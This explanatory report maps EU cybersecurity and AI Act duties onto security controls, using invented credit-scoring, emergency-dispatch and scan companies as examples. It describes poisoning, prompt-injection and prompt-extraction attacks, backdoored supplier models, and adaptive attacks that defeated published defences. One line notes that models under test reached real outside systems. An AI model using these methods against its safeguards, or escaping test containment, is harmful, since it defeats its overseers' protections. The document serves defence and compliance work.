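| CRA: exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours; 72 hours; 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Product and type of report; then the general nature of the flaw and any mitigation; then severity, impact and correction |
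| CRA: severe incident | Manufacturer | Same | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after the 72-hour report | As above, with an initial assessment at 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73: serious incident | Provider (a deployer must alert the provider and the authority) | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No fixed list in the Act; the first report may be incomplete, and an investigation must follow |
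| NIS2: significant incident | Essential or important organisation | National incident response team or authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after the 72-hour report | Suspected malice and cross-border effects; then severity and impact; then cause and remedies |
| DORA: major incident | Financial firm | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification and at most 24 after awareness; 72 hours after the first report; one month after the second | Basic facts; then an update; then cause and costs |
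| GDPR, Article 33: personal data breach | Organisation responsible for the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Type of breach, approximate number of people, likely consequences, remedies |

The CRA duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and they also cover products already on the market. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the reporting period starts once the manufacturer has, after an initial assessment, a "reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting a flaw. The manufacturer doesn't have to report exploitation it already knew about before 11 September 2026. Fines for breaching the CRA can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

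The duties can also conflict. The CRA requires the software company to fix the flaw quickly. Article 73 of the AI Act forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless it has first informed the authorities. Three weeks after the attack, the compromised model may be the only evidence of why certain applicants were rejected. The company and the bank should therefore keep a copy of a compromised model before they restore the old one, even if nobody yet suspects a serious incident.

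### Is there a single place to report?

Only the CRA has a single reporting platform. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported in mid-September that it was live. A manufacturer files once, and the report reaches ENISA and the relevant national teams. The other reports in the table go elsewhere.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider EU portal, also run by ENISA, for reports under laws including NIS2, DORA and the GDPR. The proposal would have changed where companies file NIS2 reports but not the triggers or deadlines, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* by the law firm Kennedys. Telefónica pointed out in *Regulatory Simplification* that the proposal also left out AI incidents. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE wanted both the CRA and the AI Act included, according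 to its *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026).

Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states opposed a central portal, which they considered complex and a possible risk to national security. CENTR, which represents national internet domain registries, added that most supervision depends on where a company is established, so the portal would mainly help a limited number of companies, normally from outside the EU.

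On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would have its own entry point, and the EU would provide only an information point. Negotiations can begin once Parliament agrees its own position. For now, companies should plan for separate reports and prepare one internal record of the facts that staff can use to fill in each form.

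### Should companies report flaws they haven't fixed?

In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the CRA, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule. They warned that it would give dozens of government bodies access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which criminals or foreign spies could steal and governments could use for surveillance. They also feared that companies would become less willing to work with researchers who find flaws. They proposed that companies report flaws only after a fix was available.

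Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline. Their main reply to critics was that the duty covers only flaws attackers are already using, not those that only a friendly researcher has found. When criminals are breaking into banks through an unpatched upload page, a prompt warning lets other banks disconnect theirs without waiting two weeks for a patch.

The final rules also include safeguards. The reports are not public, although Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (2026) describes them as public. The early warning requires little more than the names of the manufacturer and product and the type of report, and the 72-hour report requires only general information about the flaw. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirms that the receiving national team can delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives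 only an outline. Before the launch, an outside contractor, national response teams and the EU institutions' security service tested the platform.

These safeguards answer much of the objection, because a thief who broke into the platform should find few working instructions for attacks. But a flaw becomes much more dangerous when knowledge of it spreads from one criminal group to every group, and vague information may now be enough to spread it. The European Commission told its expert group in June 2026 that new AI models have advanced abilities to find and exploit software flaws, so an attacker with such a model might need only the product's name and the general type of weakness. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by keeping early reports brief and telling the national team how sensitive the information is.

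The 24-hour rule still seems right for flaws that attackers can use against many customers, if those customers can protect themselves before a patch exists. The rule is harder to justify for a model weakness that takes months of retraining to fix and that users can do nothing about in the meantime.

### Rules outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest of the four countries' laws to the EU's. It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to manage risks, provide human oversight and document their safety measures. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly €20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

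China has binding rules for particular technologies instead of a single AI law. Providers of public generative AI services must meet requirements on training data and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. China's reporting duty for unpatched flaws is also broader than the CRA's. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, even if no one is exploiting them.

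The United States has no general federal law comparable to the AI Act, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, the country's best known, is voluntary. Binding duties come from state laws and sector-specific rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law would not cover an ordinary credit-scoring company, but an American bank hit by the same attack would have to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours.

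The United Kingdom relies on a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, alongside binding laws on data protection and connected consumer products. The code explicitly mentions indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not. A provider that sells in both the UK and the EU could use the code to fill in its EU threat model.

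## How is a legal duty turned into a security control?

A provider turns a legal duty into a security control by working out how an attacker could do harm through its particular system, choosing measures against the attacks that matter, testing them and recording the results. Article 15 of the AI Act names the attacks but leaves these steps to the provider. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard to cover them, prEN 18282, which contains cybersecurity specifications for high-risk AI systems.

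### How settled is the standard?

The draft dates from May 2026, and CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the final version in January 2027. Following it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the final version in the Official Journal. The table of contents, the introduction and most of the definitions are free to read, but the full draft costs at least €149.80 from DIN, the German standards body. The free part shows the order of the steps and the headings under each one, but not the detailed requirements.

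The final version may differ little from the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the comment stage ends in approval, the two bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do so here, the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman raised this with the Commission in November.

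Providers have one finished standard to work with, which covers quality management. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists it as published and the rest as still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents this standard as a route to meeting Article 17, so the standard helps more with the written procedures around security work than with choosing defences.

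### From the control room to a list of risks

A third imaginary company sells software that ranks emergency calls for ambulance control rooms. A call-taker talks to the caller while a language model reads the live transcript and gives the call a priority from 1 (send an ambulance now) to 5. A dispatcher sees the ranked list and can change it. The company bought the model from a supplier and trained it further on 400,000 past calls, each labelled with how urgent it turned out to be. Every six months, the company retrains the model on new records from twelve ambulance services. The AI Act lists systems that set priorities for emergency dispatch as high-risk, so its main duties apply from 2 December 2027.

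The order of the steps below comes from the draft standard, while the details are invented to illustrate them.

The company begins with the system's circumstances and assets. CEN and CENELEC distinguish the environment, meaning long-term factors such as the phone network and staffing, from circumstances, which are short-term conditions that create or shape a risk. A control room can't refuse calls or ask callers to log in. On a quiet night, a wrong ranking may do no harm because an ambulance is free. During a storm, with eighty calls waiting, the same error could kill someone, so the company should assume an attacker would strike then.

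The assets are whatever needs protection. Here they include the training records and their labels, the model's parameters, the company's written instructions to the model, and the callers' details. The draft has a mandatory annex on AI-specific assets. It leaves out conventional security, such as protecting the servers and phone lines, which the company has to handle with other standards.

Next come vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in the system itself. The company finds three:

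- Staff at any of the twelve ambulance services can edit the urgency labels.
- The model reacts strongly to certain phrases, and it may treat a caller's words as instructions.
- When the model explains a ranking in free text, it sometimes repeats details from past calls.

The definitions also narrow the vague term "model flaws" in Article 15. CEN and CENELEC define a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. They add that flaws exist independently of attacks, so the company should look for them before anyone exploits them.

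The company then identifies threats and links each one to a vulnerability. An employee with a grudge could relabel past calls. A caller could learn which phrases bring an ambulance faster. Someone with a control-room login could question the system about a celebrity's overdose. The company rules out threats that have no vulnerability to exploit. For example, if the software never accepts audio files from outside, nobody can attack it with a doctored recording sent by email.

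The company now decides which risks are relevant. It should be careful with the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk, which comes from the Cyber Resilience Act and concerns "loss or disruption". A note to the definition refers to harm to an organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people. If someone poisons the model so that it ranks calls from one poor district slightly lower, the company may lose nothing for months while patients die. The company should therefore score each risk by what it could do to callers before considering its own losses. CEN and CENELEC intend the results to feed into the provider's overall risk management, which is covered in a companion draft, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

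### Five kinds of measure

For each relevant risk, the company selects measures. CEN and CENELEC use "measure" for any technical or organisational action against a risk, and sort measures into the five kinds that Article 15 lists. Against poisoned training records, the company could use all five:

- **Prevent:** It accepts only records that an ambulance service has digitally signed, and a second person must approve any change to a label.
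- **Detect:** It compares the labels from each district with those of the previous six months and looks for unexplained shifts.
- **Respond:** When it finds a suspicious shift, it stops the retraining, suspends the account that made the changes and warns the control rooms.
- **Resolve:** It removes the altered records, returns control rooms to the last trusted model and retrains.
- **Control:** A fixed rule outside the model keeps any call that mentions someone not breathing at priority 1, whatever the model recommends.

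CEN and CENELEC use "control" here in a narrower sense than in "security control", to mean measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. The control room needs this kind of measure most, because it can't close for the weeks it could take engineers to find the altered records.

The draft covers each of the five kinds separately under data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, giving 25 headings. A provider can use this grid to find gaps. Many companies would fill the "prevent" boxes and leave "resolve" empty, then discover during an attack that nobody kept the previous model. The grid is less useful for language models because threats specific to generative AI share one undivided heading of about a page, even though prompt injection is probably the easiest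 way to attack the dispatch software.

### Testing, documenting and substituting

The draft has separate headings for testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model exploitation, and for red-team exercises, in which testers combine methods as a real attacker would. Other headings cover what the testers assume an attacker knows, which events require a new test, and the acceptance criteria. The company should settle all of these before it sees any results.

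Documentation follows the order of the analysis: circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and finally the instructions for use. An assessor who asks why the fixed rule about breathing exists should be able to trace it back to the labels that outsiders can edit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each cited standard will include an annex mapping the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, so the assessor can also trace the rule back to the law.

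The draft's introduction allows a provider to use alternative measures where a recommended technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. Suppose the final standard recommends differential privacy to protect callers' data. The company tries it and finds that the added noise makes the model miss 9% of drownings instead of 3%, because drownings are rare in the training data. It could instead remove names and addresses from the transcripts before training, and replace the model's free-text explanations with a fixed list of reasons. The documentation should contain the drowning results, the reasoning behind the substitute measures, and a test of how much of callers' data the model still leaks with them in place.

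This flexibility is sensible, since a standard that forced the company to miss drownings would be worse than no standard. But the introduction does not specify who decides what is reasonably attainable or whether cost counts. A provider could use the same wording to avoid an effective but expensive defence. Notified bodies and authorities will have to examine these justifications closely, and they should be suspicious of any without test results.

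### Three attacks, from duty to evidence

The table applies the method to three attacks on the dispatch software.

| Legal duty | Threat | Control | Test | Evidence | Responsible person | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) (data poisoning) and Article 10 (data governance) | An employee of an ambulance service relabels one district's urgent calls as minor | Signed records; second approval for label changes; fixed rule for callers who report no breathing | Plant altered records in a copy of the data; count how many pass and whether rankings of trusted calls change | Log of record origins; list of rejected records; dated test report | Head of data engineering | Each retraining; a new ambulance service; an unexplained shift in one district's rankings |
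| Article 15(5) (adversarial examples) and Article 14 (human oversight) | A caller uses phrases that raise the priority, or speaks instructions to the model | Keep callers' words separate from the model's instructions; show the dispatcher any conflict with the call-taker's own assessment | Testers read out normal and manipulated versions of the same call; measure the change in priority | Call scripts; results for each attack type; record of dispatchers' changes | Head of product safety | A new model version; a newly published injection method; a rise in changes by dispatchers |
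| Article 15(5) (confidentiality attacks) and GDPR, Article 32 | A person with a login extracts details of past callers | Remove names and addresses before training; fixed list of reasons instead of free text; query limits | Add invented callers to the training data and try to extract them; attempt membership inference | Extraction results; record of removed fields; query-limit settings | Head of security, with the data protection officer | A new output feature; a new data field; any appearance of an invented caller |

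The control on callers' input is deliberately mild and only alerts the dispatcher to suspicious calls. Lowering the priority of those calls would sometimes delay help for people who were panicking or whose relatives were telling them what to say. Sending an ambulance to someone who exaggerated does far less harm than not sending one to someone who is dying. A security team that thought only about stopping attackers might have chosen to block the call.

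The "responsible person" entries also need some care, because a person who runs a control is badly placed to judge it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for model providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code also calls for them to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. It doesn't bind the dispatch company, but the company could divide responsibility the same way. The head of data engineering would own the poisoning risk, the security team would monitor it, an internal auditor would check the tests, and a board member would oversee all of them. A small company may not have four people for this,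 but somebody other than the risk's owner should at least sign the test report.

### What other catalogues add

Several other catalogues overlap with the European draft. None gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but each covers something the dispatch company might otherwise miss.

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223, which grew out of the UK's voluntary code of practice. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes it as a baseline for the whole life of an AI system, and like the UK code, it covers indirect prompt injection. Its most useful addition is probably its rule on retiring systems. According to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, organisations must securely dispose of or transfer models, datasets and configuration when they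 retire a system. If an ambulance service changes suppliers, the old model may still contain traces of callers' data, and the AI Act does not make clear how long the provider remains responsible for it.

In December 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers attackers who use AI as well as attacks on AI. For the dispatch company, the obvious case is someone who floods a control room with hundreds of synthetic voices. That attack would work even if the ranking model had no weakness, so a team working only from Article 15's list could overlook it. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt US federal agencies' catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, such as a fine-tuned predictive model or an AI agent. They should suit companies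 that already use that catalogue.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, adds assigned roles, regular management reviews and a certificate from an outside auditor. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard sets requirements for processes but doesn't specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act. A certificate would show that the dispatch company manages its AI work systematically, but not whether anyone can poison the ranking model.

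Another catalogue, by Buscemi and colleagues, divides the Act's duties into eleven groups and lists ways to verify each. It labels every method as either a control on how people work or a test of how the system behaves, and records whether the method targets data, the model, processes or the finished product. These labels make one-sided evidence easy to spot, including in the catalogue itself, which lists only red teaming under "robustness to attacks". Red teaming might reveal that the dispatch model is poisoned, but it would not keep altered records out.

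A single control can meet requirements in most of these catalogues. Suppose the dispatch company allows no new model into a control room until staff have repeated the attack tests and a named person has approved the results. The European draft has a heading for life-cycle events that require testing, and ETSI expects organisations to reassess security after major updates. NIST's federal catalogue requires organisations to analyse a change's security impact before making it, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to control planned changes. The company needs one procedure and, for each release, one dated report listing the clauses it covers.

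No catalogue helps much with the Article 9 duty to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The European draft comes closest, with headings for risk acceptance and acceptance criteria. But a standard that covers both credit scoring and emergency calls can hardly set how many callers may wait longer because someone fooled the model. The company has to propose a limit and defend it, preferably after asking the doctors and dispatchers who will work with it.

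### Compliance checks written as code

Some of this work can run automatically. A compliance check written as code is a rule that software evaluates whenever engineers try to release a new version. For poisoned records, the dispatch company's rule might look like this:

```
block the release if
    any training record has no valid signature, or
    the poisoning test is older than this model, or
    more than 2% of planted records passed the filter
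```

If any of the conditions is true, the release stops and the software records which one. If none is true, it records that result as evidence too.

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) wrote 43 such criteria for systems that generate text, divided them into six modules, and linked each result to an article of the Act.

| Module | Criteria | What it checks | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
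| Data lineage | 7 | Where training data and retrieved documents came from | Before release |
| Risk registry | 8 | Whether a change calls for a new risk review | Before release |
| Robustness testing | 9 | Whether the system resists a set of attacks | At release |
| Output monitoring | 5 | Whether answers differ between demographic groups, and whether generated content carries a label | At release |
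| Oversight hooks | 7 | Whether people review enough of the system's actions | In use |
| Audit logging | 7 | Whether logs are complete, searchable and protected against tampering | In use |

Software can't check whether robustness is "appropriate", so Paul and Nandy make the provider declare a number. The system must resist at least this share of attacks:

required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

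The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop the provider will accept. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, eventually, a harmonised standard. If the dispatch company claimed 97%, tolerated a drop of 2 percentage points and used a floor of 94%, it would need 95%. The software stores all three inputs with their sources so that an assessor can challenge them.

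The formula makes the judgement visible, which is better than hiding a number in a script, but the result depends heavily on the floor. Without a higher floor, a provider that claimed only 80% would need just 78%. There may be no published benchmark for attacks on emergency-call ranking, in which case the company would choose the floor as well as the baseline.

Paul and Nandy tried the criteria on two systems in use at companies, a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day and a marketing text generator subject only to the Act's lighter transparency duties. For comparison, legal and engineering experts audited both systems by hand. The software reproduced all eight of the experts' findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator, including three that could lead to fines. Auditing the chatbot with the software took 18 hours of labour instead of 72. People spent 14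 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it flagged, so the saving came mainly from automating the collection of evidence.

Two of the chatbot findings matter most for security. Nobody had tested the chatbot against attackers, and when Paul and Nandy ran 200 attacks, 23% of the attempts to extract its hidden instructions succeeded, as did 8% of the attempts to obtain prohibited advice. The company had also been rebuilding the collection of documents that the chatbot consulted without any new risk review, while the chatbot's rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. No attacker was involved, but one could have inserted false documents through the same rebuilds. One of Paul and Nandy's rules would catch unreviewed changes by comparing a digital fingerprint of the document collection with the one from the last assessment and requiring a review if they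 differ.

The results are promising but limited. Paul and Nandy timed the work on only one system. They don't report whether they fixed the criteria before seeing the experts' findings, and rules written afterwards would naturally reproduce those findings. The 18 hours also seem to leave out the time needed to write and maintain the rules. That time would matter little to a company that releases every week, but quite a lot to one that retrains twice a year. The "43/43" in their results covers only their own criteria, not the whole Act. Schnitzer and colleagues found 87 requirements in Articles 9 to 15 alone.

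Checks at release also miss harm that arises from a sequence of actions. Suppose the dispatch company adds an AI agent that reads callers' medical notes and sends updates to hospitals. Both actions are permitted, but reading one patient's notes and then messaging the wrong hospital is a data breach. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a check before every step. It would estimate the probability of a violation from which agent is acting, what it has done so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. They argue that written instructions only make violations less likely, while ordinary access rights ignore the agent's earlier actions. Their argument is convincing for this kind of leak, but they present a concept without experiments. Someone would also still have to write rules that caught the leaks without delaying urgent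 messages.

### Which duties resist automation?

Paul and Nandy leave out quality management, the conformity assessment procedure and registration, because these concern what an organisation does rather than the state of its software. They also assume that the provider already knows whether its system is high-risk, since that is a legal judgement.

Other duties are only partly suited to code. Software can confirm that someone signed a statement accepting the residual risk, but not that the decision was reasonable. It can run every known attack from a list, but Article 9 also requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse that nobody has listed yet. It can count how often dispatchers change a ranking, but a rate of 1% could mean either that the model is excellent or that the dispatchers are too tired to question it. Kaptein and colleagues raise the same worry about human approval of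 agents' actions, since reviewers who face too many requests may approve them without scrutiny.

Automated document checks, like compliance checklists, can pass a recent, signed report that describes a weak test. Companies should automate checks on facts that software can observe directly, such as signatures, dates, versions and test results, and use the time saved for judgements that software can't make.

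### Who controls what when the model comes from someone else?

Paul and Nandy call a company that builds on a bought model a deployer, but under the AI Act that company is usually a provider. If an ambulance service's engineers built a ranking tool on a general-purpose model and used it in their control room, the service would be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties. A service that buys a finished high-risk system can also become its provider by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it.

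Paul and Nandy divide the evidence by layer, which is reasonable because each organisation can document only what it controls. The supplier of the original model controls its training, and Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. A company that builds on the model may rely on that summary instead of documenting billions of web pages it never saw, so Paul and Nandy's software checks only that the summary exists and is machine-readable. They are right that the supplier is responsible for the summary, but the summary is weak evidence of security, because a supplier could publish a good one for a model that contains a backdoor.

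The dispatch company therefore needs its own protection against a compromised model. It can verify the supplier's digital signature on the file and open the file first on an isolated machine, because CEN and CENELEC warn of models containing malicious code that runs on loading. It can also test the model for suspicious behaviour, although no test can rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger. The written agreement that the Act requires between provider and supplier should cover what the company can't see, for example by stating how quickly the supplier will report a break-in.

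The agreement matters even more if the model runs on the supplier's servers, because the company has no file to check and the supplier could replace the model overnight. The company's attack test results would then be for a model no longer in use. The company should insist on a fixed version and enough notice to repeat the tests before any change.

The dispatch company fully controls the data it uses for further training and has to document where it came from. In Paul and Nandy's chatbot case, this layer failed. The supplier's summary was in order, but a third of the company's 42,000 fine-tuning examples came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

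Documents that the system looks up while it runs are another layer to protect. If the dispatch software consults local treatment guidelines, a false guideline could change its rankings even if nobody alters the model. Article 15 refers to manipulated training data, but the European draft's definition of data poisoning also covers data that a system retrieves or uses in operation. The company should record who may edit the guidelines and keep every version of them.

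The ambulance service controls the accounts, the staff and the calls. As deployer, it must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell the provider about risks it notices. The provider's security can depend on how the service operates the system. For example, the test results may hold only if each dispatcher has a personal login. If the dispatchers share one password, the query limits no longer help identify who is extracting callers' data. The provider should state such assumptions in the instructions for use and design the software to refuse shared accounts where it can.

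## What evidence shows that a defence works well enough?

The best evidence that a defence works is that skilled people who understood it tried hard to break it and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how many separate attempts they made and how many a real attacker could make. For a few defences, a mathematical guarantee can replace some of this testing, though only against certain attacks. A defence that passes its security tests may still cause the provider to breach another legal duty, for example by leaking patients' data or by making more mistakes about small groups of people, so the provider has to test for that too.

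### Turning "appropriate" into a test plan

Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of protection, so the provider has to set a goal that is specific enough to test, unlike "our model is robust". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and against which changes in the input. For the scan company, the goal might be that the software must keep flagging collapsed lungs when someone with a hospital login alters the images.

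The test plan must then state what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) divides black-box attackers into those who can see the model's scores and those who see only its final answers. If the scan software displays "urgent, 83%" instead of "urgent", an attacker can see whether each small change to an image moves the score in the right direction. The company should also assume that attackers know how the defence works, because former employees will know and documents leak.

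The plan also needs an attack budget, meaning the number of queries, computing power and skilled time the testers get. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing budgets before the evaluation and reporting a sequence of results, such as the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Otherwise a company could look at all the results and publish only the most flattering one.

The acceptance threshold is the highest attack success rate the company will tolerate at a given budget, and Article 9 requires the company to set it in advance. It should apply to the most effective attack, not the average, because a real attacker will use whichever attack works best. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading image classifiers against several kinds of altered image and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

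A test result applies only to the version that the testers attacked. The scan company retrains its model every three months, so it needs to repeat a short set of attacks each time and run a full exercise whenever it changes the defence or the software around the model. It also needs to retest when new attacks emerge because, as Nolte and colleagues note, Article 8 requires providers to take account of the state of the art.

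Security testing itself needs containment, as incidents in 2026 showed when models under test reached real outside systems.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. A static test replays a fixed collection of older attacks. Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but developers often build their defences with the same attacks in mind, so a good score may show only that the defence stops those attacks.

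Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce content that its developer forbids. The team used programs that refine each attack based on earlier results, and held a competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

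The failures included very different kinds of defence:

- Two defences that use extra instructions or markers to keep the model on its task let through as few as 1% of static attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones.
- A model trained to resist known attacks went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, let through more than 90%. The fourth let through 71%.
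- One defence depended on a hidden check that attackers supposedly would not know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A company that runs only automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that people can find.

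These figures show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not how few resources this takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources, and they consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A disgruntled hospital employee with a few hours to spare poses a different threat from a research team with a cluster of processors. A provider can rely on that difference if its threat model justifies it, but it should then claim only that the defence stops casual attackers.

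The pattern also predates language models. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven were not robust. Those seven only obscured the signals that standard attacks use to find weak points, and attacks tailored to each defence broke them. *TriShieldRAG* also describes a newer defence, for systems that look up documents, whose detection thresholds were public, so an attacker could defeat it just by reading the specification.

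Some defences have held up in testing. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a layered defence that stopped 94% of injected instructions in a static test and 87% in an adaptive one. None of the 12 adaptive attempts to make the system authorise an action succeeded, but so few attempts are, on their own, compatible with the attackers' true success rate being as high as 22%. The result is credible mainly because the design prevents injected text from authorising anything, a property the researchers checked exhaustively as well as by attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed, while an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

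In both studies, the part of the defence that held up did not depend on the model's judgement. This supports using simple limits outside the model, like the fixed rule about breathing in the emergency-call software. But such limits work only where a programmer can specify exactly what must not happen. No simple filter can check whether a chest scan shows a collapsed lung, so the scan company still has to test how easily attackers can fool its model.

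### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to fool the scan software, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the probability of all 300 failing would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt is no higher than about 1%. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper bound as 3/n when all n attempts fail.

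A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The table shows how many clean trials it takes to rule out a persistent attacker. The last two columns assume the true rate equals the upper bound. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

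| Failed attacks in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of success within 100 attempts | Chance of success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a company would need about 5,800 trials with no successful attack. Limiting queries per account may be easier than proving a lower success rate per attempt, because it reduces how many attempts an attacker gets.

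The calculation also shows that the scan company has to specify what it means by "attempt" in its earlier threshold, under which an attacker with an ordinary login and 1,000 queries should succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. If an attempt is one query, an attacker who uses all 1,000 will almost certainly succeed at least once against a system that only just meets the threshold. If an attempt is a campaign of up to 1,000 queries, the threshold is strict, but 300 trials could take 300,000 queries.

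Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many queries it contains, because each query builds on the answers to earlier ones. Counting an expert's 100 connected probes as 100 trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Expert campaigns can still be worth running. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A campaign that fails to break the system is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable (90%) as if it is unsafe (10%). To tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts could need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

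The company should check how good its testers are by having them also attack a deliberately weakened version of the software, without telling them which version they have. If they can't break the weak version either, their failure to break the real one proves little. The company also needs to know how often the testers would break an acceptable system, which is harder to establish because nobody has a system known to be acceptable. Kaur recommends using an upper bound for that rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how much the test proves.

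### When attempts are not independent

Test cases often resemble one another. If the testers make 300 altered scans from 12 originals, 25 from each, one original that is hard to alter will produce a run of failures. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ measures how similar results are within a group. With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 scans count as roughly 88 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 1% to more than 3%.

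Attackers also learn. In the prompt-injection study with the output filter, the strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed. A company that stopped testing after 200 rounds would have recorded no successful attacks and calculated an upper bound of 1.5%. The formula would have been wrong because the attacker's chances were much better in round 260 than in round 1.

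Dependence between attempts can also make the formula too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The gap is probably because some targets are easy and others are very hard, so further attempts on a hard target add little.

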